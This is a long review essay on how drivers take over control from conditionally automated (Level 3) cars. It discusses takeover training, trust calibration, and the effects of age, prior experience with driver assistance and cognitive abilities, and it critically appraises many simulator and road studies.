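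Landman and colleagues (2018) had ten pilots practice dealing with control problems in a simulated aircraft in an unpredictable order and under varied conditions, while another ten practiced the same problems in a predictable way. In a surprise scenario afterwards, the first group understood the problem better and flew better. The groups did not differ significantly in two control tests that did not require them to apply the training to a surprise.

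The pilots with unpredictable training took longer to identify the problems during practice, so a trainer who judged the two courses by practice performance would have chosen the worse one. The same could happen with takeovers. Drivers who face a different problem each time, at an unknown moment, may look slow and uncertain in practice but be better prepared for the road than drivers who see a wreck in the same lane every two minutes and soon learn to take over quickly.

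Letting people experience automation failures can also make training more realistic. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people supervise a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Experiencing rare failures of the aid during training made people check its recommendations more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to rule out mistakes. Those who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

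Driver training needs to treat requested takeovers and silent failures differently. Practicing takeovers that the car requests when it reaches a limit prepares drivers for what the system is designed to do. In a silent failure, the car makes an error it doesn't detect, as the industrial aid did. A course with many silent failures may teach drivers to supervise a car that is supposed to need no supervision. One or two could still be useful to show that the car can be wrong without giving a warning, but that lesson conflicts with what carmakers promise Level 3 drivers.

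Ebnali and colleagues conclude that experiencing failures in training helps drivers handle their first failure on the road. Their results are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of failures. All three training groups saw or practiced urgent takeovers, routine takeovers and handbacks, so no group practiced the same movements without a failure. A fairer comparison would give two groups equal practice, one with only planned takeovers and the other with some urgent ones.

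Drivers could practice with surprises in a virtual reality headset, without a full flight-style simulator. The hazard could be a wreck, missing lane markings or a failed sensor, and the next lane could be free in some drives and occupied in others, so that changing lanes is sometimes the wrong choice. Some drives should end without a takeover request. Trainees should also read or watch a film for long enough to lose track of the traffic, because they need to practice looking up and making sense of an unfamiliar scene.

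### Judging whether training has worked

*Getting back in the loop* (Portron, Perrotte and colleagues, 2024) shows that drivers can still have much to learn after successful practice. The researchers prepared 51 students with two urgent takeovers, and nobody crashed in either. In the first, a police car blocked the lane after 30 seconds of automated driving, and drivers had just under five seconds to respond. In the second, after about three and a half minutes, a pickup stood in the middle of a crossroads, and drivers had three seconds.

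The students then watched a film while the car drove itself for between 5 and 60 minutes, depending on their group. At the end of the drive, they had to take over with a time budget of 8.3 seconds. After a ten-minute break, they repeated the drive with the same hazard. Their performance changed markedly between the two test drives, even though they had already coped with two shorter time budgets in practice. Practicing with a police car and a pickup had not been enough for their performance to level off.

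This could mean that skills learned with one hazard transfer poorly to another, or that practising takeovers after half a minute of automated driving is poor preparation for taking over while watching a film. The change in the second drive may also come partly from drivers recognizing the hazard. All three explanations are reasons for trainers to test people with an unfamiliar hazard after a long stretch of automated driving.

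Shaw and colleagues tested their drivers shortly after the course, and Ebnali and colleagues offered theirs a break of only 30 minutes before the test. But owners may have their first urgent takeover months after buying the car, when they have forgotten the course and no longer expect a request. Same-day results can rule out training that doesn't work even at first, but they can't show whether training still helps over the first year of ownership.

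Trainers also have to measure more than how quickly drivers take over. In Ebnali and colleagues' experiment, headset training cut the first takeover time by more than a third but did not significantly increase the margin to the obstacle. CHAT greatly increased mirror checks but did not improve steering. Each course seems to have improved mainly the skills drivers practiced in it, so a carmaker can't assume that drivers who take over faster also look around more, or that those who look around more steer better.

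A suitable test would record takeover time, the smallest time to collision, and whether the driver looked into the next lane before steering into it. The next lane should be free for some drivers and occupied for others. Suppose that after training, drivers take over in three seconds instead of four, but 40 percent still steer without looking. On an empty road, their failure to look hardly matters and the training looks like a success. If one driver in four has a car alongside, 10 percent would steer towards it without looking, and taking over one second sooner would not prevent the collision.

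## Setting expectations and trust

A training course or a sales brochure affects how much drivers trust an automated car before they first use it. That trust influences what they do while the car is driving, and so how ready they are when a takeover request comes. If a few well-chosen paragraphs can make drivers readier, they could be a cheap supplement to practice. But a description that helps to sell the car may leave its owner less prepared to take over.

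### Trust, reliance and the next request

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) uses Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, the belief that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is what people do, such as leaving the car in control or looking away from the road. Trust and reliance usually go together, but a tired driver may rely on a car they don't much trust, and a driver who trusts the car may switch the automation off because they enjoy driving.

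Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current situation. Too much trust is overtrust, and too little is undertrust. A trust rating alone therefore isn't enough to judge calibration. A driver who rates their trust in the car at six out of seven may be right to do so on a clear motorway but overtrusting it in fog that blocks its sensors.

Level 3 drivers also have to trust the car both to drive and to recognize its limits and request a takeover in good time. A driver may doubt that the car could get through road works but feel sure that it will give a warning before it reaches them. A single rating of trust in the car combines these two beliefs.

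Drivers' expectation that a takeover request may be about to come is separate from their trust in the car. It can change within seconds, while trust stays the same for weeks. Drivers who trust the car completely will still expect a request when the navigation system shows road works ahead, and drivers who distrust it can be too absorbed in a phone conversation to expect one. To separate the two, researchers could give everyone the same description of the car but tell only half that a request is likely on the next stretch of road.

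Trust can affect a takeover by changing where the driver looks. Ayoub and colleagues cite work by Hergeth in which people with more trust in the automation checked the road less often while doing another task. In another experiment, drivers with high initial trust spent more time on other activities and less time monitoring the road than drivers with low initial trust. Drivers who trust the automation more are likely to need longer to understand the traffic when they look up.

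Trust may also affect which activity a driver chooses. A driver who expects an uninterrupted hour may pick up a phone or laptop instead of listening to the radio, and will then probably take over more slowly.

Finally, trust may make drivers quicker or slower to act on a takeover request. Drivers who trust the warning should act on it at once, while those who have had several false alarms may first look for a reason. But drivers who trust the car's driving may wait for it to deal with the hazard. This hesitation probably matters less in the most urgent cases. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, found that people took a system's accuracy into account when they had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, but with less time they made simple, cautious choices whatever it suggested.

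### How trust falls and recovers

Researchers at Ulm University tracked drivers' trust in two simulator experiments. In the first, 31 people with an average age of 24 played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway and overtook slower vehicles. After each overtaking maneuver, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants to rate their trust on a seven-point scale. Everyone received a takeover request early in the drive and another at the end. Halfway through, the car malfunctioned for 16 of them, giving a warning, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road.

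The second experiment had 47 participants and no takeover requests. Some participants learned beforehand that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and bring the car to a safe stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

| Event | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust at the next rating |
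|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction without explanation, first experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second takeover | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
| Malfunction without explanation, second experiment | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction explained in advance | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell by about a quarter of a point after the first takeover and by twice as much after an unexplained malfunction. It recovered by the next rating both times. The malfunction had no lasting effect on trust, since the two groups in the first experiment did not differ significantly at the last rating before the second takeover.

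However, trust did not recover after the second takeover. Repeated requests may wear trust down even if a single one doesn't, but the way trust was measured could also explain the result. The researchers suspected that ratings dipped whenever they used a longer questionnaire, and they used a longer one for the final rating. That rating also came soon after the takeover, so participants had little time to regain confidence.

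Advance information seems to have prevented the fall in trust. It also didn't reduce trust at the start of the drive, which is useful for carmakers worried about frightening customers. The evidence is thin, though, because only 23 people in the second experiment had the malfunction, and they were split between the informed and uninformed groups. The researchers also found a significant dip in one group but not the other, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the two dips.

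The informed group also had both an explanation and a practice stop, and either could have helped. The explanation may have helped more, because everyone in the first experiment had experienced a malfunction during practice without learning the reason for it, and their trust still fell when the car malfunctioned in the main drive.

In other experiments, too, drivers usually kept their trust in the system after a takeover. Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust*, tested 80 German and Chinese drivers in a simulator. Takeover requests lowered trust only temporarily, and both nationalities trusted the system more after the drive than before it. Drivers in Hergeth's later comparison of forms of preparation also ended the drive with more trust than they had at the start.

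Gold, Körber and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, asked 72 people aged 19 to 79 to fill in a questionnaire before and after a simulated motorway drive with three takeovers. Their trust rose, but they rated the safety benefit of automated driving lower than before, a change that questions about trust alone would have missed. The takeovers may have taught them that the car reliably alerts the driver when it needs help, but also that it can't handle every situation itself.

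### Limits that drivers never meet

The Ulm experiments each lasted a single session. Beggiato followed drivers for longer in a doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*. It is about adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead while the driver steers and watches the road. The sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in.

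In the first of two experiments, 51 people drove the same 56 kilometers of simulated highway three times within six weeks. They all used the same cruise control, but each group of 17 had read a different description of it. One group read a correct description, another read an idealized one that left out the problems, and the third read one that added problems that never occurred.

With experience, the other two groups came to understand the system much as the correctly informed drivers did, but trust did not follow the same pattern. It grew steadily among drivers who had read the correct description and, from a lower level, among those who had read about too many problems. Among drivers who had read the idealized description, trust fell from drive to drive and did not recover.

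This contrasts with the quick recovery in Ulm, where drivers had one malfunction, which ended in a safe stop, and knew that the car had a safe mode. Drivers given the idealized description kept using the system and encountered problems that the description had left out. People may forgive a single surprise more easily than a description that repeatedly proves wrong, because repeated errors give them reason to doubt the rest of it.

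Beggiato also measured how well drivers anticipated problems. Drivers did a visual task throughout each drive, and those who expected trouble should have done less of it as the difficult situation approached. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task from the first drive. Those given the idealized description did so only after they had met the problem once, and for a commuter that first encounter could be an emergency.

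The second experiment, reported separately in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, took place on real roads. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control read the relevant parts of the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times in two months. Trust followed a power curve. Most of the change came during the first drive, and trust leveled off after the fifth, when each driver had covered 185 kilometers in about three and a half hours.

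In both experiments, drivers tended to forget limits they never encountered. In the simulator, this was partly a good thing, because the problems that one group forgot did not exist. On the road, however, drivers forgot real limits that they had learned about from the manual but that their route never exposed. Drivers have no easy way of telling whether experience is correcting a false belief or making them forget a real limit.

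Level 3 drivers are likely to have the same difficulty. A commuter who takes over at the same exit every day is reminded of that limit several times a week, but gets no such reminder of what the manual says about a failed sensor. After a few months, the commuter may understand routine takeovers well but have almost no idea of what urgent ones involve. Beggiato recommends reminding drivers periodically of the limits, for example on the car's display. These reminders should focus on limits the driver hasn't met recently, which the car could identify from its record of takeovers. It is unclear whether drivers would keep reading the reminders after seeing many of them.

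### Different drivers behind one average

Average trust can stay level while some drivers' trust rises and others' falls. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) studied 70 students in a desktop simulator with eight takeover events, such as a deer on the road or a bus that stopped suddenly. Some students received eight justified takeover requests, some received eight requests of which four were false alarms, and some received no request for four of the events. The students rated their trust in the car every 25 seconds.

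The researchers then used a clustering method, which groups people whose data are similar, and found three profiles:

| Profile | Drivers | Trust before the drive (0 to 1) | Trust during the drive (0 to 1) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believers | 31 | 0.55 | 0.69 | tended to rise |
| Oscillators | 23 | 0.65 | 0.61 | swung up and down with recent events |
| Disbelievers | 16 | 0.42 | 0.45 | fell or stayed low |

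Trust during the drive averaged 0.61 across all 70 students, the same as for the oscillators alone. This average describes neither the believers nor the disbelievers well, and even the oscillators spent much of the drive above or below it. The students with the highest trust beforehand were not those who trusted the car most during the drive, so a questionnaire at the dealership would be a poor way to identify drivers who will later rely on the car too much.

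These profiles are more useful as a warning that averages can hide differences between drivers than as a classification of drivers. The clustering method divides any set of people into as many groups as the researcher asks for, and Avetisyan and colleagues included the car's performance among the 48 features they used. A student whose car missed four hazards had good reason to become a disbeliever, so some differences between the groups may reflect how the car performed rather than differences between the people. The researchers also report that oscillators were significantly more agreeable than disbelievers, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The features included personality, emotions and trust, but not how well anyone took over.

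If the profiles prove accurate, they would affect what carmakers should tell drivers. Another warning about the automation's limits could help a believer who has stopped thinking about them, but might persuade a disbeliever to leave the automation off. An oscillator may need an explanation soon after each takeover request, before that event outweighs all earlier experience.

### Whether calibrated trust improves takeovers

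The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at the Technical University of Munich. Forty people read or heard an introduction meant either to raise or to lower their trust in a Level 3 car, then took a 17-minute simulated highway drive. According to Realtime Technologies (2019), a company that makes driving simulators, one group learned about the benefits of automated driving with no mention of accidents, and the other learned what could go wrong. During the drive, participants met two situations in which they could choose to take over and one in which they had to take over to avoid hitting an obstacle.

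Drivers given the favorable introduction looked at the road less and at their other task more. In the critical situation, they took over 1.15 seconds later on average, and their minimum time to collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. If each group had 20 people, chance alone would split six crashes this unevenly in only about 1 of 50 experiments. The delay is slightly longer than the one-second gap between first and second takeovers, so what drivers learn in advance may matter as much as a practice takeover, at least on the same day.

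However, both introductions were slanted, so it isn't clear whether praise made one group slower or warnings made the other faster. The warnings may also have done more than reduce trust. People who have just learned what can go wrong are likely to expect a problem in the next 15 minutes, which could speed up their takeovers even if their general trust in the car stayed the same. That expectation would also fade sooner than a change in trust.

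Accounts of the optional takeovers also conflict. The researchers state that drivers with the favorable introduction had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the automation, while Realtime Technologies reports that the other group took control 2.5 times as often. The second version makes more sense, since people who distrust a system have more reason to step in, but a safety argument shouldn't depend on either.

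The experiment shows that lower trust went with better takeovers, though it doesn't show that calibrated trust did. A driver who distrusts the car everywhere may respond quickly to a wreck, but only by also supervising the car throughout the rest of the journey, when it needs no supervision.

Ayoub and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily the two can be confused in measurement. To produce overtrust or undertrust, they first showed 42 students ten videos in which an automated car either always coped or always failed. The students then watched 20 more videos in which the car failed one, four or six times. Each video paused before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take over. Their trust ratings adjusted quickly to the car's accuracy, but the first ten videos still influenced their choices, so habits of reliance may persist after trust has changed.

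The overtrusting students' choices matched the car's performance more often, but that doesn't necessarily mean they had better judgment. The car coped in at least 14 of the 20 videos, so a student who never took over would have matched its performance at least 70 percent of the time without stepping in before any of the crashes. To measure calibration, researchers have to count separately how often people take over when the car will fail and how often they do so when it won't.

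Gaze measurements have not settled the question either. Hergeth's work cited by Ayoub and colleagues links higher trust to less monitoring, and the Munich introduction experiment found the same. But Hergeth and colleagues found no connection between trust ratings and behavior in the experiment with German and Chinese drivers. Gold and colleagues saw gaze change in the expected direction but could not confirm that it measures trust. Drivers can also look at the road or away from it for reasons unrelated to trust, such as having nothing more interesting to look at or receiving a message.

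Evidence from adaptive cruise control suggests that when something goes wrong, drivers' knowledge of the system matters more than their trust in it. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, found that drivers' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, while their trust in it had no effect. With only 26 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. Its result still fits Beggiato's, in which correctly informed drivers trusted the system more and more, yet paid attention when a problem was likely. Their high trust did no apparent harm because they knew when not to rely on the system.

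A proper test of trust calibration at Level 3 would give one group of drivers an accurate list of the car's limits, another a favorable description of the car, and a third a general warning that it is unreliable. If calibrating trust works, the first group should watch the road as little as the second on ordinary stretches and be as ready as the third near a listed limit. The final takeover should come at a listed limit for half of each group and without a visible reason for the other half. If accurate information helps only at the listed limits, it has taught drivers when to expect a request, and it would do little to prepare them for a sensor failure on an empty road.

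Until someone runs such a test, the claim that calibrated trust improves takeovers is plausible but largely unproven. The evidence against encouraging overtrust is stronger. A carmaker that describes only the benefits of automation risks slower takeovers and, on Beggiato's evidence, doesn't gain lasting trust.

### Whether drivers should keep watching

A takeover that goes well could make the next one worse if it raises trust and the driver stops watching the road. Gold and colleagues' finding that trust rose after three takeovers supports this concern, as does the decline in drivers' attention over a week of simulated commuting.

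The immediate effect of a request may be the opposite. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, by the vehicle inspection company DEKRA, describes the company's experiment in which people spent about 35 percent of a ten-minute period monitoring the driving before a takeover request and 44 percent after one. The share rose to 54 percent after a silent error. DEKRA regards this as a loss of comfort, since drivers did less of what they wanted. The effect on trust was less clear, as ratings did not differ significantly between drivers whose request had an understandable reason and those whose request had none.

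These findings are compatible if drivers become more watchful for some minutes after a takeover request, then less watchful as the car keeps driving without trouble. The added watchfulness would help a driver who gets two requests close together, but not one who gets them months apart.

Defenders of Level 3 can also reply that a driver who stops watching is doing nothing wrong. Wandtner's dissertation on automated driving describes Level 3 drivers as free to stop monitoring for a time. By this standard, the trusting drivers in Munich were using the car as intended when they looked away. If drivers have to keep watching to avoid a crash, either the time budget is too short or the system isn't really Level 3.

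This reply is convincing for routine takeovers but less so for urgent ones. A rule that lets drivers look away doesn't shorten the time they need to understand the traffic when they look back, and six drivers in Munich ran out of time. Because the rule permits inattention, the carmaker has to show that drivers can manage a takeover after a long spell of it. Relying on them to watch the road would give them back a duty that the system was supposed to remove.

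Drivers still need to know what they have agreed to. An honest introduction could explain that they may watch a film, that the car will signal them to take over at road works and in heavy rain, and that it may occasionally do so with only seconds' notice and for no reason they can see. Advice to "stay alert" is easier to write, but it contradicts the permission to watch a film and doesn't explain what to do when the signal sounds.

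## Allowing for age and earlier experience with driver assistance

Many of the experiments described so far tested students or other young volunteers. Buyers of expensive Level 3 cars are likely to be older, and many will have used driver assistance for years. Before a carmaker adapts its training to either group, it needs to know whether those drivers do worse at their first takeover and whether they improve at a different rate with practice. Studies that average several takeovers per driver can't separate these two effects.

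### Starting point and rate of learning

Suppose that younger drivers take 3.5 seconds at their first takeover and 2.7 seconds at their fourth. Here are three possible results for older drivers:

| Group | First takeover | Fourth takeover | Average of the two | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger drivers | 3.5 s | 2.7 s | 3.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Older drivers, case A | 4.1 s | 3.3 s | 3.7 s | 0.8 s |
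| Older drivers, case B | 4.1 s | 2.7 s | 3.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Older drivers, case C | 3.5 s | 3.3 s | 3.4 s | 0.2 s |

In case A, older drivers are always slower than younger drivers but learn just as much. In case B they start slower and catch up, and in case C they start level and fall behind. Cases B and C have the same average but call for different measures. Practice before the first journey would be especially valuable in case B. In case C practice does little for older drivers, so a longer time budget would probably help them more.

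The interaction between group and repetition, which is the older drivers' improvement minus the younger drivers' improvement, distinguishes the cases. It is zero in case A, 0.6 seconds in case B and −0.6 seconds in case C. It cannot be calculated from an age difference at a single takeover or from a difference in averages.

The interaction can also depend on whether improvement is measured in seconds or as a percentage. If older drivers improve from 4.0 to 3.2 seconds and younger drivers from 3.0 to 2.4, both improve by 20 percent, but the older drivers gain 0.8 seconds and the younger ones 0.6. Seconds are the better unit for safety because the time budget is also in seconds.

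### How older drivers take over

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age on takeover time. In the best-known experiment on the subject, *The influence of age on the take-over of vehicle control*, Körber, Gold and colleagues (2016) found no difference in takeover time between younger and older drivers. However, older drivers braked harder and more often, and kept a larger time to collision. Heavier traffic and a secondary task, a quiz over a hands-free phone, affected both age groups equally. Both groups also improved with repeated takeovers, and the researchers concluded that they adapted in the same way.

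That conclusion is the most direct evidence on whether older drivers learn at a different rate, but it is not very precise. All four researchers also worked on the study of trust in which 72 people aged 19 to 79 had three takeovers, so the two papers may describe the same drivers. If improvements vary between drivers as much as takeover times did in the earlier sample-size example, an experiment with 36 people in each age group could detect a difference in improvement only if it were about one second or more, which is as large as the average gain between first and second takeovers. Such an experiment would probably miss the difference if older drivers learned half as much as younger ones.

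Other researchers did find older drivers slower. In *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019) compared 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 with 39 aged 60 to 81. After a minute of automated driving in a simulator with no other traffic, a stationary car blocked the lane and drivers had 20 seconds to take over and steer around it. Each person did this once after watching the road and once after reading aloud from a tablet placed well to the side.

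| Average | Younger, watching | Older, watching | Younger, reading | Older, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until eyes, hands and feet were in position | 1.30 s | 1.37 s | 2.12 s | 2.92 s |
| Takeover time | 2.60 s | 2.35 s | 3.10 s | 4.47 s |
| Time until signaling the lane change | 6.58 s | 6.56 s | 7.41 s | 10.09 s |
| Smallest time to collision | 10.53 s | 11.96 s | 10.14 s | 8.68 s |

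When they had been watching the road, older drivers took over as quickly as younger ones and kept a slightly larger margin. Reading added 2.1 seconds to older drivers' takeover time but only 0.5 seconds to younger drivers'. After reading, older drivers took 0.8 seconds longer to get into position and then about 0.6 seconds longer to make their first deliberate input, a total gap of 1.4 seconds. Slower movement can therefore explain only part of the gap, and older drivers also seem to have needed longer to work out what to do.

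The older drivers also drove less smoothly. Their peak acceleration averaged 2.95 m/s², compared with 2.26 for younger drivers, and their steering varied more. But nobody crashed, and the only dangerously close pass was by an older driver who had been reading. Even the slower group had plenty of time with 20 seconds available, but a delay of 1.4 seconds would matter far more if drivers had only five.

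The choice of task may explain why Li and colleagues found an age difference where Körber and colleagues did not. Körber's participants answered questions on a hands-free phone and could keep looking at the road, but Li's had to look away to read aloud from a tablet. Li and colleagues also point out that participants in earlier studies could interrupt their task whenever they liked. They cite an experiment by Molnar in which drivers had no set task, and those aged 65 to 75 behaved much like those aged 25 to 45.

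Older drivers may choose easier activities when the choice is theirs. In *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation* (2016), a thesis that appears to be the basis of Clark and Feng's 2017 article, Clark let 17 drivers aged 18 to 35 and 18 aged 62 to 81 decide what to do while the car drove. The younger drivers mostly used an electronic device, and the older ones tended to talk. Their activities did not impair takeovers overall, though older drivers who were more absorbed tended to brake harder. According to a report from the VDA, the German automotive industry association, older people also fear giving up control and want to be able to monitor the car. On the road, these tendencies could make up for some of the slowness that Li and colleagues measured.

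Clark also compared warning times of 4.5 and 7.5 seconds. Older drivers gained more than younger ones from the longer warning, and they even responded sooner with it, although drivers generally respond later when they have more time. Stress may be the reason, since Li and colleagues cite research in which it impaired older people's decisions. A longer warning may therefore help older drivers by reducing stress as well as by giving them more time.

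Bad weather, however, reduces the value of an early warning. In *Investigation of older driver's take-over control performance in highly automated vehicles*, Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018) report takeovers in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Age affected how quickly and how well drivers took over, and takeovers were slower and worse in snow and fog. The numbers of drivers, their ages and their annual mileages are identical to those in the 2019 paper, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same drivers and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

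The fog limited visibility to about 100 meters. On the simulated motorway, the car was travelling at 27 meters per second and requested a takeover 536 meters before the obstacle. A driver who kept up that speed wouldn't see the obstacle for about 16 seconds and would then have less than four seconds to react. Slowing down immediately is the sensible response, and it gives a cautious driver more time to react than a confident driver who keeps going fast.

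### Similar times, different outcomes

Drivers with the same takeover time may have used it differently. Suppose a younger driver spends 1.5 seconds getting into position and another 1.5 seconds choosing to steer. An older driver takes two seconds to get into position, then brakes one second later as a precaution and looks around while the car slows. Both have a takeover time of three seconds, but the older driver has braked to allow more time for a decision the younger driver has already made.

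Braking also increases the time to collision, so one would expect older drivers, who brake more, to have the larger margin that Körber and colleagues found. Whether the cautious style is safer depends on the traffic behind, as in the earlier example of two drivers approaching a wreck.

*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 people in one critical takeover each, with a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead and two faster cars approaching in the next lane. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply before changing lanes, and 22 merged between the two cars. Most of the 50 who crashed hit the first of the faster cars. These figures don't show that braking is always better, since some of those who crashed may also have braked.

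### Which older drivers take part

Older volunteers are probably fitter and more confident than other drivers their age. Li and colleagues recruited many of their participants through a user group for older motorists and included only active drivers, which left out people who had given up driving because they found it hard. Older people are also more prone to simulator sickness, so those who expect to feel unwell may not volunteer.

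The choice of younger volunteers can distort the comparison too. In the Newcastle sample, the younger drivers came mainly from the university, and nine of the 37 drove more than 6,000 miles a year, compared with 23 of the 39 older drivers. Clark's younger group had an average age of just under 20, so few of them can have had much driving experience. If experience helps, comparing practiced older drivers with inexperienced younger ones hides part of the effect of age.

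This bias matters less to a carmaker, because people who have stopped driving won't need to take over from a Level 3 car, but it matters more for the claim that automation will let older people keep driving for longer. The experiments are most likely to miss people who would have stopped driving without automation, and these people might have trouble with the takeovers that the automation leaves to them.

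### What drivers bring from driver assistance

Someone who has used adaptive cruise control or a Level 2 system already knows that automation has limits. They have probably had to brake because the car was slow to respond, and they know how to switch the system off. Psychologists call this benefit from earlier learning positive transfer. According to *Highly automated driving*, earlier research consistently found better takeover quality among drivers with more experience, either of driving in general or of assistance systems. Their takeover times were similar to those of novices, so comparing only speed would miss the benefit.

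As with Ansar and Farooq's finding, people who use such systems may differ from others in more than their experience. A fairer test would be to lend Level 2 cars to randomly chosen drivers for some months, then compare their first and later Level 3 takeovers with those of drivers who kept their ordinary cars. If the borrowers started better but the others caught up by the second takeover, experience with Level 2 would help about as much as one practice takeover.

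Earlier experience can also do harm, an effect called negative transfer. Someone who owns a Level 2 car may keep supervising a Level 3 car that doesn't need it. The opposite mistake, looking away from the road at Level 2, is much more dangerous. A driver may also be wrong about which system is on, an error called mode confusion.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, observed such errors on a highway in Gothenburg. All 16 participants commuted by car and regularly used adaptive cruise control. For about 45 minutes, they drove a Volvo with a working Level 2 system and a simulated Level 3 system, which a hidden driver operated from the back seat. Participants pressed one button to switch on Level 2 and held down two buttons to switch on Level 3, which was available only on certain stretches. Before the drive, they heard the kind of explanation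 a customer might get at a dealership.

| Error or misunderstanding | Times observed | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 11 | 5 |
| Hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Switching off Level 2 by accident | 6 | 3 |
| Confusion about the mode after a takeover request | 3 | 3 |

Participants also tried 19 times to switch on Level 3 where it wasn't available. The paper's table attributes these attempts to 15 drivers, but its text mentions only four.

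The drivers who took their hands off the wheel at Level 2 may have mistaken it for Level 3, or they may have known which system was on but carried over a habit from Level 3. They may also have been testing the car, as two who kept their hands hovering near the wheel appeared to be. The error occurred in four cases with a display that showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel and in seven with one that used a small icon, but these numbers are too small to show that the picture helped.

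Two of the three drivers who were confused after a takeover request had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but they were driving manually, with no help from the car. A car 1.8 meters wide in the middle of a 3.6-meter lane, travelling at 80 km/h and pointing one degree to the side, would reach the lane marking in about 2.3 seconds if the driver waited for it to steer. A test that timed the takeover only until the driver pressed the buttons would still count it as successful.

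The confusion occurred only at the first takeover request, although each direction had four. This fits the view that drivers correct some false beliefs after a single experience, but three cases are weak evidence. Participants may also have stopped commenting on something they had already mentioned.

Other errors persisted. Some drivers repeatedly switched off Level 2 by pressing a pedal and didn't understand why it had gone off, and some kept trying to switch on Level 3 in the wrong place. Kim and colleagues note that the car didn't show why an attempt had failed. Repetition seems to have helped little when drivers could see that something had gone wrong but not why. A short message such as "Level 3 is not available on this road" could help them learn from the mistake.

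The Gothenburg study can't show how much of this transfer came from participants' experience with their own cars, because it had no group without cruise control experience. Some of the transfer could have happened during the drive, between Level 3 and Level 2. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2. A car that offers both levels may therefore confuse even drivers who have never used assistance before.

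### Mental abilities and annual mileage

Age and experience are rough proxies for the abilities a driver uses in a takeover. *Highly automated driving* tried to measure these abilities directly. Its participants, aged 20 to 60, took nine computer and paper tests of attention, coordination, memory and planning. In the simulator, they read a moving text for about six minutes. The text stopped two seconds before the takeover request, and the first of the faster cars entered the blind spot three seconds after the request, so drivers had five seconds to notice it.

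The researchers then searched for the combination of measures that best predicted who would avoid a collision. The strongest predictor was spatial working memory, tested by having people reproduce a sequence of squares that lit up on a grid. Reproducing two more squares (one standard deviation) raised the odds of avoiding a collision by about 56 percent. For a driver with an average chance of avoiding one, that chance would rise from 56 to about 66 percent. Better hand-eye coordination raised the odds by 42 percent, and driving an extra 17,600 km a year raised them by 24 percent.

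Working memory plausibly helps because drivers have to remember a car in the mirror while they look at the obstacle ahead. Consistent with this, drivers who avoided a collision recalled more of the surrounding vehicles afterwards. Neither age nor years of holding a license helped predict success, but nobody in the sample was over 60, so this is weak evidence about the oldest drivers.

Unexpectedly, people who were better at ignoring distractions and stopping an action they had begun were more likely to crash. The researchers suggest that these people concentrated so well on reading that they found it harder to switch their attention to the road. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and an earlier experiment they cite found no such link, so the finding is not a good basis for driver training.

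The model classified 80 of the 113 drivers correctly, or 71 percent. Predicting success for everyone would have been right 56 percent of the time. The 71 percent is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of 32,767 combinations of measures using the same drivers on whom they measured its accuracy. The chosen model did worse every time they ran it on shuffled data, but they didn't repeat the search on that data, so this check doesn't remove the problem. Individually, only two of the 15 measures differed significantly between drivers who crashed and those who didn't, and neither would after a correction for the number of comparisons.

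### Training by group, by test or by result

Age is a poor basis for deciding who needs more training. Across both conditions in the 2019 experiment, older drivers took an average of 3.38 seconds to take over and younger drivers 2.84, with standard deviations of 1.71 and 0.86 seconds. If takeover times followed a normal distribution, the younger driver would be slower in about four out of ten random pairings of an older and a younger driver. A course for everyone over 60 would include many people who don't need it and leave out many younger people who do.

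Testing mental abilities would not be much better. A dealer using the model to select drivers for extra training would have picked 43 of the 113. Thirteen of those 43 would have managed without the training, and 20 of the 50 drivers who crashed would not have received it. Each person had only one critical takeover, so the tests predict performance at that takeover, and a low score doesn't mean that a driver will learn slowly. Gold's models show that drivers differ consistently over several takeovers, but not which abilities are responsible.

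It would be simpler to observe the takeovers themselves. Everyone could start with the same short course, then practice taking over after reading or watching something that took their eyes off the road, until they had managed several different hazards in a row. Slower learners would get more practice, whatever their age.

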